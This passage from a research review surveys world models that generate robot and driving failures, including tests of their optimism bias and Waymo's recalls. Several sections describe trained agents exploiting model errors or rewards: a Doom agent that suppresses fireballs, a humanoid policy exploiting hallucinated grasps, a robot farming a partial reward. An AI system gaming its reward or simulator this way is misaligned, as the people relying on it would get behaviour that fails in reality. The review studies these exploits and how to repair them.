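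Li and colleagues call the robot tests "zero-shot" because the model had trained on no real failures, although the kinds of failure were familiar from training. The corrections can adjust the gripper or shift the arm horizontally, but the format cannot represent an arm that was too high or an object that was upside down. Li and colleagues chose the four changes because current world models can reproduce them reliably. That makes sense for building a data set, but it leaves out any failures the world model predicts badly.

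### Moving a recorded failure into a new scene

Santhosh and colleagues start from failures that have already happened. Their two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components with one arm, passes it to the other and places it on a stack. Of their 66 training recordings, 29 contained a missed pickup, a slip during pickup or a drop during the handover.

FailureGen combines the motion from one of these failures with a starting scene from a successful recording. It expresses the motion as changes from one moment to the next, so the motion can start from wherever the arms are in the new scene. The world model then generates the resulting video. In one example, a reel fell outside a bin in the original failure, while in the generated video a different, blue reel falls onto the table, with different timing. The transferred motion may cause a different failure or none, so the label depends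 on what the video shows.

The world model is based on Cosmos3-Nano, a pretrained model from Nvidia, and first needed further training to learn about failures. In simulated grasping tests, Zhao and colleagues found that the original version predicted object motion poorly, with an error only 3% lower than that of a still image of the starting scene. Further training on simulated successes and failures cut the error by a quarter. Santhosh and colleagues trained their copy on the 66 real recordings.

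The researchers paired each of 27 failures with two scenes and generated two videos per pairing, for a total of 108. Of these, 75 showed a clear failure, and 69 of those showed the intended one. They added the 75 clips to the 66 recordings and trained a detector to identify whether a failure is in progress from 1.2 seconds of video. They tested it on 74 recordings from another session, which contained 36 failures.

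| Training of the detector | Failures detected | Average precision | Failure-free recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| Real recordings, equal numbers of failure and normal moments | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real recordings, five normal moments per failure moment | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real recordings and generated failures | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

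Average precision measures how well the detector ranks failure moments above normal ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Average precision and the absence of false alarms both rule out the explanation that the last detector simply raises more alarms.

The evidence is still thin. Even if the last detector found all 28 failures that its best rival found and five more, all five differences would favour the same detector in 1 of 16 comparisons by chance if the two were equally good. The last detector was also trained on 233 normal moments with 295 updates, while the best one without generated clips was trained on 525 with 400 updates. More training therefore doesn't explain the last detector's better result, but a different balance of examples might. The researchers also corrected some test labels after inspecting false alarms, which may have affected the detectors unequally.

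A second study used three tasks from ViFailback, a public collection of robot failures, and two sizes of vision-language model as detectors. Adding generated clips raised accuracy in five of the six combinations of task and model and left the sixth unchanged. The largest gain was from 84.4% to 97.0%, for the smaller model on a task with a drawer and a can. The clips helped little with placing tubes in a rack, the task on which the detectors were weakest, where the larger model improved only from 49.6% to 54.1%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 failures and 15 successes per task. If so, a detector that always output "failure" would score 89%.

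All the failures in the main test were of the three types in the training data. The session also included one recording of a different type, in which the robot dropped the reel while carrying it, but Santhosh and colleagues excluded it because it didn't fit their categories. It was the only failure in the session that could have tested generalisation to a new type, although one recording would not have been enough to prove anything.

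### How much real failure each method needed

| Method | Real failures used to prepare the world model | How the method deals with bad videos |
|---|---|---|
| StressDream | Part of 1,040 robot recordings across six tasks | Penalises untypical noise during the search |
| Dream2Fix | None added to Ctrl-World's original training data | Four automatic checks, which removed 41.9% of the videos |
| FailureGen | 29 of 66 recordings | Automatic labelling and human review, which removed 9.8% |

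StressDream needed 100 to 250 recordings per task of people controlling the robot remotely, including both successes and failures. Seo and colleagues report that training on these recordings was important for generating rare events such as spills. Dream2Fix generated its failures with the same base model but without this extra training, probably because its failures are easier to predict. When a gripper closes beside a cup, the cup mostly stays where it is, but for a spill the model has to predict where dozens of beans go.

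The method that needs the fewest recordings also produces the simplest failures. FailureGen is in between. It needs fewer recordings than StressDream, but it can only generate kinds of failure that someone has already recorded. Only Dream2Fix can directly generate a hazard that nobody has recorded, and only if an altered movement causes the hazard and the world model already predicts the result correctly.

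### What the filters can and cannot catch

Li and colleagues built the most elaborate filter. A vision-language model compares each generated video with the original success and rejects it if it shows no failure or is badly distorted. A second network estimates from the images how far the arm moved and compares this with the movement the world model was supposed to show. A third estimates the joint angles and rejects impossible or violent motion. A program also tracks 100 points across the video to catch objects that jump, stretch or flicker.

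The generated videos remained less consistent than real ones. The second network's error was about twice as large on generated failures as on real demonstrations (0.015 against 0.008 for position). Some of that gap may come from the network rather than the videos, because it had trained only on successful movements.

The rejection rates in the table aren't comparable because Dream2Fix discards a video if the altered movement turned out to be harmless, while Santhosh and colleagues count it as usable and label it a success. Their rule has an advantage for training a policy or a world model, since comparing a scene where a motion causes a drop with one where it doesn't helps show what made the difference. In the detector experiment, however, Santhosh and colleagues added only the clips that showed failures.

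None of these checks can establish that the failure would really have happened. For example, a gripper that closes a fifth of a second late might still catch the cup in reality. If the world model shows it missing, the video still passes every check as long as the arm follows its commands and the images are sharp. Researchers have to carry out the movement to find out whether it fails, as Xu and colleagues did with their altered demonstrations.

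How much this matters depends on what is being trained on the video. A detector can learn what a falling reel looks like even if that reel would not have fallen in reality. Dream2Fix takes its corrections from the program that altered the movement, so undoing the change leads back to a demonstration that worked. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such protection, because it learns from the video which movements cause the failure, and no filter has checked whether they would.

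## Tests of whether world models predict failure, and cases where agents exploited their errors

Xu and colleagues carried out several thousand altered robot movements and compared the outcomes with a world model's predictions. On most tasks, the model as released did no better than guessing.

### A success and a failure from the same start

The test begins with a recorded success from the LIBERO benchmark.

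1. A program alters the movements from a chosen moment on, in one of six ways and at several strengths, and runs them in the simulator to find out whether the task still succeeds.
2. The world model receives the situation just before the first altered movement, once with the original movements and once with the altered ones. For each, it predicts a value from 0 to 1, which should be 0 for a failure and higher the sooner the task will succeed.

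The model's optimism is the share of failing movements that get a value above 0.5. Discrimination is a separate matter of whether successes get higher values than failures. One way to measure it is the average gap over $N$ pairs,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the shared starting situation, $a_i^+$ the successful movements and $a_i^-$ the failing ones. Another is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

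A model that gives every movement a value of 0.1 has no optimism, but its values don't distinguish good grasps from bad ones. If a model instead gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.6, its optimism is 100%, but it ranks every success above every failure. A policy would learn much more from the second model, because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts receive higher rewards than others.

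These tests used Cosmos Policy, a network that predicts a robot's next movements, the images that should follow and their value. The released version had an AUROC between 0.464 and 0.518 on four groups of LIBERO tasks (0.5 is chance level). Its training data included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 recordings, so a complete lack of failures doesn't explain the poor scores.

Xu and colleagues' repair method, CureWM, keeps the network as it is and adds executed alterations to the training data. They used 242 failures and 580 harmless alterations, all from the LIBERO-Goal group. A control model got the same number of updates on the original data alone. Each cell in the table gives the control model's result, then CureWM's.

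| Task group | Optimism | AUROC | Successes mistaken for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model became much better at telling failures from successes but also somewhat more pessimistic, raising more false alarms. Optimism fell to 30% in the best of four training runs and ended between 38% and 43% in the other three. The improvement partly carried over to the Spatial and Object tasks, although the training included no altered movements from them.

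Low optimism on LIBERO-10 is misleading because the model rarely gave a value above 0.5 to either failures or successes. The scoring rule probably explains this. LIBERO-10 tasks are longer, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a success 100 steps away has a value of only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so a correct prediction can fall below the threshold. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, stayed at chance.

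The test also reuses demonstrations from the original training data, and only 53 of the 484 failures on LIBERO-Goal came from demonstrations outside it. Optimism on those failures fell from 28% to 11%, but all 53 came from only three demonstrations.

### Kinds of failure left out of the retraining

Xu and colleagues also retrained the model without one kind of alteration, then tested it on that kind. None of the driving or robot studies tested a policy this way, so this is the most direct evidence on whether learning about some failures helps with others. The table combines their two groups of test cases and shows the model's optimism.

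| Alteration left out | Failures tested | Released model | First retrained model | Second retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes too weakly | 56 | 71% | 36% | 29% |
| Gripper opens too early | 67 | 72% | 33% | 40% |
| Hand oscillates during contact | 32 | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Wrist tilts | 57 | 68% | 72% | 72% |

A weak grip and an early release both end with the object outside the gripper, so examples of one may well teach the model about the other. A tilted wrist has less in common with the other failures, and retraining didn't help with it. This pattern fits a model that recombines familiar parts but can't predict an unfamiliar interaction.

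These figures measure only optimism, so some of the improvement could come from a general shift towards pessimism. That can't explain all of it, because such a shift should have lowered the wrist-tilt figure too. The training data still included the other demonstrations and the 300 original failures, which may have contained a few failures of the missing kind.

### Altered demonstrations and a policy's own failures

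Running the policy in simulation can also produce failures to train on. Xu and colleagues ran one for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 distinct failures from these runs and another on 140 from altered demonstrations, matched task by task. Both models also trained on the same 580 harmless alterations, for 7,500 updates each.

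| Training data | Average value of successes | Average value of failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures lowered the values of successes and failures almost equally, while the altered demonstrations lowered mainly the values of failures. This is probably because an altered demonstration matches a success up to the moment of the mistake, so the model has to use the action to tell them apart, as expected from the argument about one action per context. By contrast, none of the policy's failures shared even its first movement exactly with a recorded success from the same start.

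However, the test consisted of altered demonstrations of the same six kinds, which favours the model trained on them. A fair comparison would also test both models on new policy failures. Xu and colleagues don't claim that such failures are useless in general.

The alterations also need to be executed, so that each recording can be labelled correctly as a success or failure. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 altered recordings as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, the gap on the test cases was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for correct labels and the same longer training. The mislabelled model looked less optimistic than the correctly trained one on its own training cases, but only because it gave successes low values too.

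### Better predictions without better control

The repair also worked on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which predicts video but no value, so they checked whether the predicted final image was closer to the recorded success or to the recorded failure. Over two rounds of tests, the number of failing movements whose predicted final image was closer to the success fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. Three people judged the first round without knowing which model had made each video. They saw success in 8 of 15 videos from the model before repair and in none from the repaired one. The image measure therefore counted more false successes than the human judges did, but both found fewer after the repair.

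There is no evidence yet that repairing the model makes robots perform better. On LIBERO, average task success was 96.6% with the repaired model and 96.8% with the control model. In another simulator, RoboCasa, the robot did worse on two tasks. After 5,000 updates on altered grasps, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts instead of 28, and closed a double door in 23 instead of 30. Cosmos Policy both predicts and acts, so training it to reproduce failed movements can make its own movements worse. A separate world model wouldn't have this problem, but Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy inside a repaired model.

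### Twelve video models given failing actions

Xu and colleagues took their six alterations from *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which covers more models. It tested 12 model configurations on three levels: whether objects behave physically, whether the video follows the commanded action, and whether an action that should fail does fail in the video. Vision-language models scored the videos and agreed with human experts on over 85% of a held-out sample.

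The failure test gives the model an ordinary scene and an altered action. If $Y = 1$ means that the generated video $\hat v^-$ shows success, the optimism bias is

$$OB = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat v^-)\,\right],$$

averaged over scenes, alterations and strengths, and the benchmark's "failure preservation" score is $1 - OB$. The most interesting comparison involves DreamDojo, a robot world model in two sizes, before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot that mostly succeeded.

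| Model | Normal tasks completed in the video | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same after further training | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same after further training | 92% | 12.8% |

Training on successes made the models far better at showing a task done properly, but made the smaller one worse at showing failures. The larger model was no better than the smaller one at showing failures, either before or after this training. The percentages are consistent with about 39 test cases per model, which would make the smaller model's decline about 2.4 standard errors and the gap between the two models before this training about 3.7. Size made almost no difference for another model, Cosmos-GR1 (17.5% and 15.4%).

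Among models that take written instructions, the share of failures preserved ranged from 31% to 87%. Their instructions described the mistake, and that description may give away the outcome, so these results don't establish that they predict failure better than models that receive raw movements.

More seriously, Yang and colleagues assumed that every altered action fails, without carrying any out. When Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of alteration on LIBERO-Goal, 1,196 of 1,680 altered recordings still succeeded. Even at full strength, letting the object slip while carrying it made only 5 of 56 attempts fail. *MiraBench* uses other robots and may use harsher alterations, but wherever an alteration is harmless, the benchmark marks a correct prediction of success as optimism. It also doesn't report how well a model distinguishes successes from failures, so a model that showed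 every task failing would get a perfect score on this level.

### Contact that the robot never made

*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of assumed outcomes by running the test actions in a simulator. It tested six open models on more than 18,000 cases from three simulators. Three of its five tests check whether the robot in the video makes the commanded movement, and the other two check whether objects respond correctly to the robot's actions.

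In a case study with a robot stacking cubes, researchers increased a disturbance to its movements until the stacking failed and kept failing. This took a disturbance of 0.05 in the simulator, 0.374 in the LingBot-VA model (about 7 times as much) and 1.78 in Cosmos-3-Nano (about 36 times as much). A policy that practised in either model could learn to be far too careless, because it would only see failures after mistakes much larger than those that cause failures in reality.

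The fourth test checks for hallucinated contact. Co and colleagues set up scenes in which the robot moves but never properly touches the object, which they confirmed in the simulator. The model passes if it predicts that the robot moves and the object stays put. Averaged over the six models and three simulators, the pass rate was 75% when the object was an extra one added to the scene and 54.5% when it lay close to the robot's path. The rate was 38.6% when the scene looked like a grasp but the commands didn't produce one, for instance because they never made the gripper hold on.

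The reverse mistake, in which the robot touches an object and nothing happens, was rare in these models. Driving models make a similar mistake when they remove a car just before impact. The robot and driving models both generate what usually happens in their training data, where grippers pick things up and cars don't crash.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a pass rate of 85.7% for hallucinated contact on LIBERO, so the object still moves without cause in up to one case in seven. Ctrl-World, the best of the six other models tested, passed 77.5%.

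The fifth test measured whether the world models generate the correct outcome of a real contact. A vision-language model classified each generated video as one of eight interactions. When the correct outcome was the robot knocking something over, the six world models generated it in only 3% to 8% of cases. When it was the robot dropping an object, they did so in 23% to 36%. Both are common failures for household robots, so a designer who relies on one of these models to generate them would often get something else.

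Co and colleagues also tested whether such errors affect a policy. For one task, they had three world models generate training videos from the same starting images and actions, then trained a policy on each set. All the policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time on standard trajectories, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the large differences on unfamiliar ones. There, the policy trained with the most accurate world model succeeded 53% of the time, the next 34%, and the one trained with the least accurate 21%. With only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, but the size of the differences makes chance a less likely explanation.

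Many robot experiments use a vision-language model to supply rewards. When one judged the generated videos of unfamiliar movements, it rated 91.7% as following the command, while people rated 42.2% that way. Following a command isn't the same as completing a task, but a judge this lenient could hide a world model's errors from the people who train with it.

### Fireballs that never came

All of these tests use a fixed list of actions. A policy in training searches for actions that score well, so it can run into an error in the model far more often than a fixed test would suggest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the policy may also keep the resulting habits when it no longer uses the model.

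The classic case is Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent from 2018. In some rollouts of the world model, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. No movement has these effects in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber suspected that their design made the exploit easier because the controller received the model's internal memory as an input, so it could learn to push that memory into a state from which no fireball would follow.

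They then trained controllers at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's predictions more random. The scores are average survival times in steps, out of a maximum of 2,100, with the standard deviation over attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
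| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model were no better than random play in the game. Someone choosing a temperature from the model's scores alone would have picked the worst one. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the actual game to find that 1.15 was best.

Two different errors seem to explain these numbers. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. The model predicts a mixture of possible next frames, and sampling at low temperatures almost always selects the most probable one, in which no fireball appears. The agent didn't need to exploit anything because the hazard was missing. A model that gives every policy the same score isn't exploitable under the formal definition, but an agent can't learn to dodge in it.

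At higher temperatures the fireballs came back, and the agent could gain from tricks that prevented them. More randomness makes such tricks less reliable, because the model no longer reacts the same way each time to a given movement. Too much randomness makes the task so hard that the agent learns less, although the controller trained at temperature 1.30 was the steadier one.

Raising the temperature, like StressDream's search for collisions, can produce a hazard only if the model has learned to predict it. The *Doom* model had learned about fireballs from thousands of recorded games.

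### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, with a much larger model and a physical robot. They trained a policy for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. The policy learned from scratch, without demonstrations, in a video model with 1.4 billion parameters.

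The policy found at least two shortcuts. In one, it moved the hand into the pose for lifting, and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it without being touched. Both are hallucinated contact of the kind that Co and colleagues measured, and training for reward favours them because they are easier than a real grasp.

Amigo and colleagues repaired the model by using the exploits to find its errors.

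1. They trained a policy in the world model until it earned high rewards by a shortcut.
2. They ran this policy on the real robot, where the shortcut failed, and recorded what happened.
3. They added the recordings to all the earlier data. A person labelled which frames showed the desired behaviour.
4. They went back to the model trained on the original 16.5 hours of recordings, gave it 3,000 further updates on the enlarged data set, and trained a new network to predict the reward.
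5. They trained a policy in the repaired model and started again.

Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset also explored the world model to find places where it behaved strangely. In videos generated by the repaired model, the box stayed on the table until the hand gripped it. The final policy grasped and lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated demonstrations.

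This is good evidence that a policy can learn a real grasp in a repaired world model. It is weaker evidence for the repair itself, because the paper gives no success rate for a policy trained before the seven rounds. Without the repair, the two shortcuts would presumably have failed every time, but 4.4 more hours of ordinary recordings might have removed them too. Comparing the repair data with an equal amount of ordinary recordings would settle this.

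The quality of the model mattered. When Amigo and colleagues repeated the training in a smaller recurrent model, the resulting policies failed all 30 attempts across three robots. The smaller model's predictions on the humanoid task were also overconfident, varying little between samples compared with the size of their errors.

Some shortcuts come from the reward rather than the world model. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, and reaching the goal earned more than approaching the cube. With short training episodes, a standard learning algorithm produced a policy that repeatedly approached the cube and backed away to collect the smaller reward. Better predictions would not have fixed this behaviour, because the reward favoured it.

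### Correcting the model from judgments of realism

RENEW, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, corrects a world model using judgments of realism, without further robot trials. In each round, a judge picks the most realistic of a few imagined events, which gives one comparison with each of the others. Training then makes the preferred event more probable relative to the rest, and the next round uses the updated model.

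If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an event $\sigma$, the assumed probability that the judge prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

For a single step, this reduces to $p_0/(p_0 + p_1)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the model's probabilities for the two events. Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to stopping and 0.7 to passing through. If a judge prefers stopping, the loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Once the model's probabilities shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11.

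The wording of the question matters when people compare an agent's attempts. In one maze example, an agent reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, while the legitimate route takes seven. Someone asked which attempt is better might choose the shorter one and so reinforce the exploit, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

Choosing which states to ask about also matters. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 judgments about randomly chosen states raised a pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the random questions overwrote some of what the model had already learned. In mazes, with 1,600 judgments, RENEW's lead over random questions shrank from about 7 percentage points in the smallest mazes to less than 2 in the largest.

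RENEW aims to stop agents from exploiting a model's errors, but these experiments measured only prediction errors and uncertainty. Bhamidipaty and colleagues didn't train a policy in the repaired models to see whether it still found shortcuts. The judge was a program, so we don't know how well the method copes with human mistakes. If all the candidates come from the model, a judge also can't choose an outcome that the model never generates. For example, RENEW could teach a model that cars don't vanish if some candidates showed a crash, but not if every candidate showed the car ahead disappearing.

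### The price in real failures

| Repair | Real failures needed | Other data | Effect on a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on altered movements, robot arm | 90 for one task | 24 harmless alterations and 31 ordinary successes | Not tested |
| Retraining on the exploiting policy's attempts, humanoid | Not counted, within 4.4 hours of recordings | 16.5 hours of earlier recordings | 8 of 10 grasps, with no test before the repair |
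| Judgments of realism, mazes | None | 1,600 judgments by a program | Not tested |

The humanoid's training episodes lasted 6.4 seconds, so 4.4 hours is enough for about 2,500 attempts. Many must have failed, since the researchers chose policies that relied on impossible events. A failed attempt wastes little more than time when a robot hand closes on air, but testing a car that had learned to expect obstacles to vanish would mean driving it at one.

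Altering demonstrations gives engineers more control over the damage, because they choose the mistake and its strength before the robot moves. But they may have to repeat the work for each task. When Xu and colleagues applied the repair from the cup task to picking up a cube, they found no clear benefit, while failures recorded on the cube task did help. Staging the failures in a hand-built simulator, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues did for grasping, would take less work, but the simulator must compute the failure correctly.

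## Deployed driving systems: what observation can and cannot show

Companies with cars on public roads can observe some failures without staging them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a world model for simulating rare hazards in February 2026. By the end of November it had recalled its cars at least four times, twice because they drove into closed freeway lanes. It also reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Neither the recalls nor the crash figures show whether training on generated failures works.

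### What Waymo and Xiaomi disclose

The Waymo World Model is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo (2026) trained it further to generate lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can control how the simulated car drives and where the roads and other road users are, and they can change the weather or the whole scene with written instructions. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with the car acting differently, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

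It is less clear whether the driving system trains on these scenes or is only tested on them. Waymo writes that they provide "a more rigorous safety benchmark", which means testing, and that they "proactively prepare" the system, which may mean training. But engineers could also prepare a car by finding a weakness in a simulated test and fixing it by hand. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the scenes as worlds for the technology to train on. Waymo's announcement doesn't give the share of training that uses generated scenes, the learning method, or any results from before and after such training.

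It also contains no comparison of predicted and real outcomes. Waymo reports that the model stays realistic when the simulated route departs far from the recorded one, where 3D reconstructions break down. That would remove a serious limit of the reconstructed streets that Lin and colleagues used. However, a simulated flood can look realistic even if the car drives through deep water as easily as through shallow water.

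Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also makes cars, is more explicit about training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares an existing driving policy with one trained further by reinforcement learning in a world model. The additional training improved the collision rate, the share of scenarios completed and the time to collision, which measures how close the car came to hitting something. But the comparison was in simulation, and the illustrated examples, in which parked vehicles block the way, use scenes generated by the world model. If the same model was used for both training and testing, model exploitation could explain some of the gain.

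### comma.ai's steering policy

comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, has published both its method and some results from the road. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a steering policy in a learned simulator and released it to users.

1. They trained a world model with 500 million parameters on 400,000 one-minute clips of driving. It generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's positions.
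2. They also gave the model one second of video from later in the same recording, so that its rollouts lead back to where the human driver ended up.
3. The policy drove in this simulator. At each step, the world model also produced a path from the car's current position to that recorded future, and the policy learned to imitate the path.

The method uses no reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But unlike a policy that only copies recordings, the policy practises correcting its own small mistakes, such as drifting towards the edge of a lane. Goff and colleagues tested three versions in MetaDrive, the hand-built simulator also used for CAT.

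| Training | Returned to a good lane position | Completed a lane change | Error on held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Practice with geometrically warped images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Practice in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy trained only on recordings predicted human driving most accurately but drove worst. The simpler simulator, which shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, worked as well as the learned world model, so the gain in these tests came from practice in recovering and did not require a learned world model.

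The warped images also gave the policy a shortcut. The distortions grew as the car moved away from its recorded path, and the policy used them to choose which way to steer. To discourage this, Goff and colleagues added noise that limited how much information about each image reached the part of the policy that chooses actions.

About 500 users then drove with the system for roughly two months. They used its steering for 29.9% of their driving time with the world-model version and 27.6% with the warped-image version. This shows that people will drive on real roads with a policy trained in a world model. It is only weak evidence about safety, because the paper gives no crash figures and the users never drove with the version trained only on recordings. A conventional cruise-control system also handled the speed, including slowing for other vehicles.

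The design would need to change before it could teach a car to avoid accidents. The simulator pulls each rollout towards the future that a human driver reached in the recording. In one example, a traffic light turned green in the simulation to match the later video. When Goff and colleagues commanded the simulated car to drift half a metre sideways, it drifted less. The simulator is useful for learning to steer, but it misrepresents what happens after a serious driving mistake because it understates the mistake and then helps to correct it.

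### Waymo's recalls and crash record

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a final remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood.

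Closed freeway lanes were harder to handle. Waymo described the first series of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the second series.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
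| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits on freeway driving, then a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | – | New software on all driverless cars, with freeway driving resuming from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off by cones | Freeway rides paused nationwide, then a second recall |

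California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department cited the construction zones and a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. At the end of November, the company still had no final remedy for the second recall.

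According to Fortune, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in an analysis covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The recalls don't contradict this figure, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November.

Even 270 million miles is a small sample for measuring deaths. At the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. If deaths occurred independently, a fleet no safer than average would still have no deaths about 5% of the time.

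### Why the world model gets neither credit nor blame

The 82% figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. Measuring the effect of the world model would require comparing them with Waymo cars trained without it, and no such fleet exists. Waymo gives all its driverless cars the latest software, and in June it did so within two weeks. That is sensible when the update fixes a safety defect, but it leaves no similar cars on the old version for comparison.

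The timing is also a reason not to give the world model much of the credit. When Waymo announced the model, its cars had already driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles, almost three quarters of the distance on which the 82% figure is based. Waymo may have used the model before announcing it, but earlier methods could still account for much of the good record.

Comparing crash rates before and after February wouldn't show what caused any difference, because other things changed too. The number of driverless cars covered by Waymo's recalls rose from 3,791 in May to 4,488 in November, and the new cars may drive in different places. A single repair can also combine several changes. According to NHTSA, the software changes in June included better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them and lower speeds near them. Waymo also improved its information about planned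 closures and increased the help available from remote staff. If incidents had stopped after that, outsiders could not have known which change was responsible.

The failures are just as hard to attribute. If Waymo uses generated scenes mainly for testing, the closed-lane incidents show that the tests missed a problem or that the repair was inadequate, but they are not evidence about training. The world model may also have prevented other incidents, which a recall report would not record. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo's responses to flooded roads, school buses and construction zones were all quick fixes followed by further incidents. If so, the cause may be how the company handles early warnings rather than how it trains its cars.

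### Missing, wrong or badly handled simulations

But if Waymo does train its cars on generated hazards, what happened on the flooded road could have three explanations, each requiring a different fix.

Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a faster road. The February demonstration video showed a flooded cul-de-sac, but it isn't evidence that the driving system practised there, let alone at 40 mph. If those scenes were missing, the fix would be to generate them. Another recall, in November, may reflect a similar gap in simulation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A simulator that always kept the officer in view would give the driving system no practice at this.

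Alternatively, the model may have generated floods with the wrong consequences. If a simulated car could roll slowly through deep water and come out the other side, the policy would learn that slowing down is enough, and the real car did slow down. To avoid this, the world model would need accurate data on what deep water does to a car.

It's also possible that the simulation was right and the driving system handled the situation badly. Perhaps the reward penalised stopping on a fast road too heavily, or another part of the software overrode a correct decision. A better world model would not help in either case.

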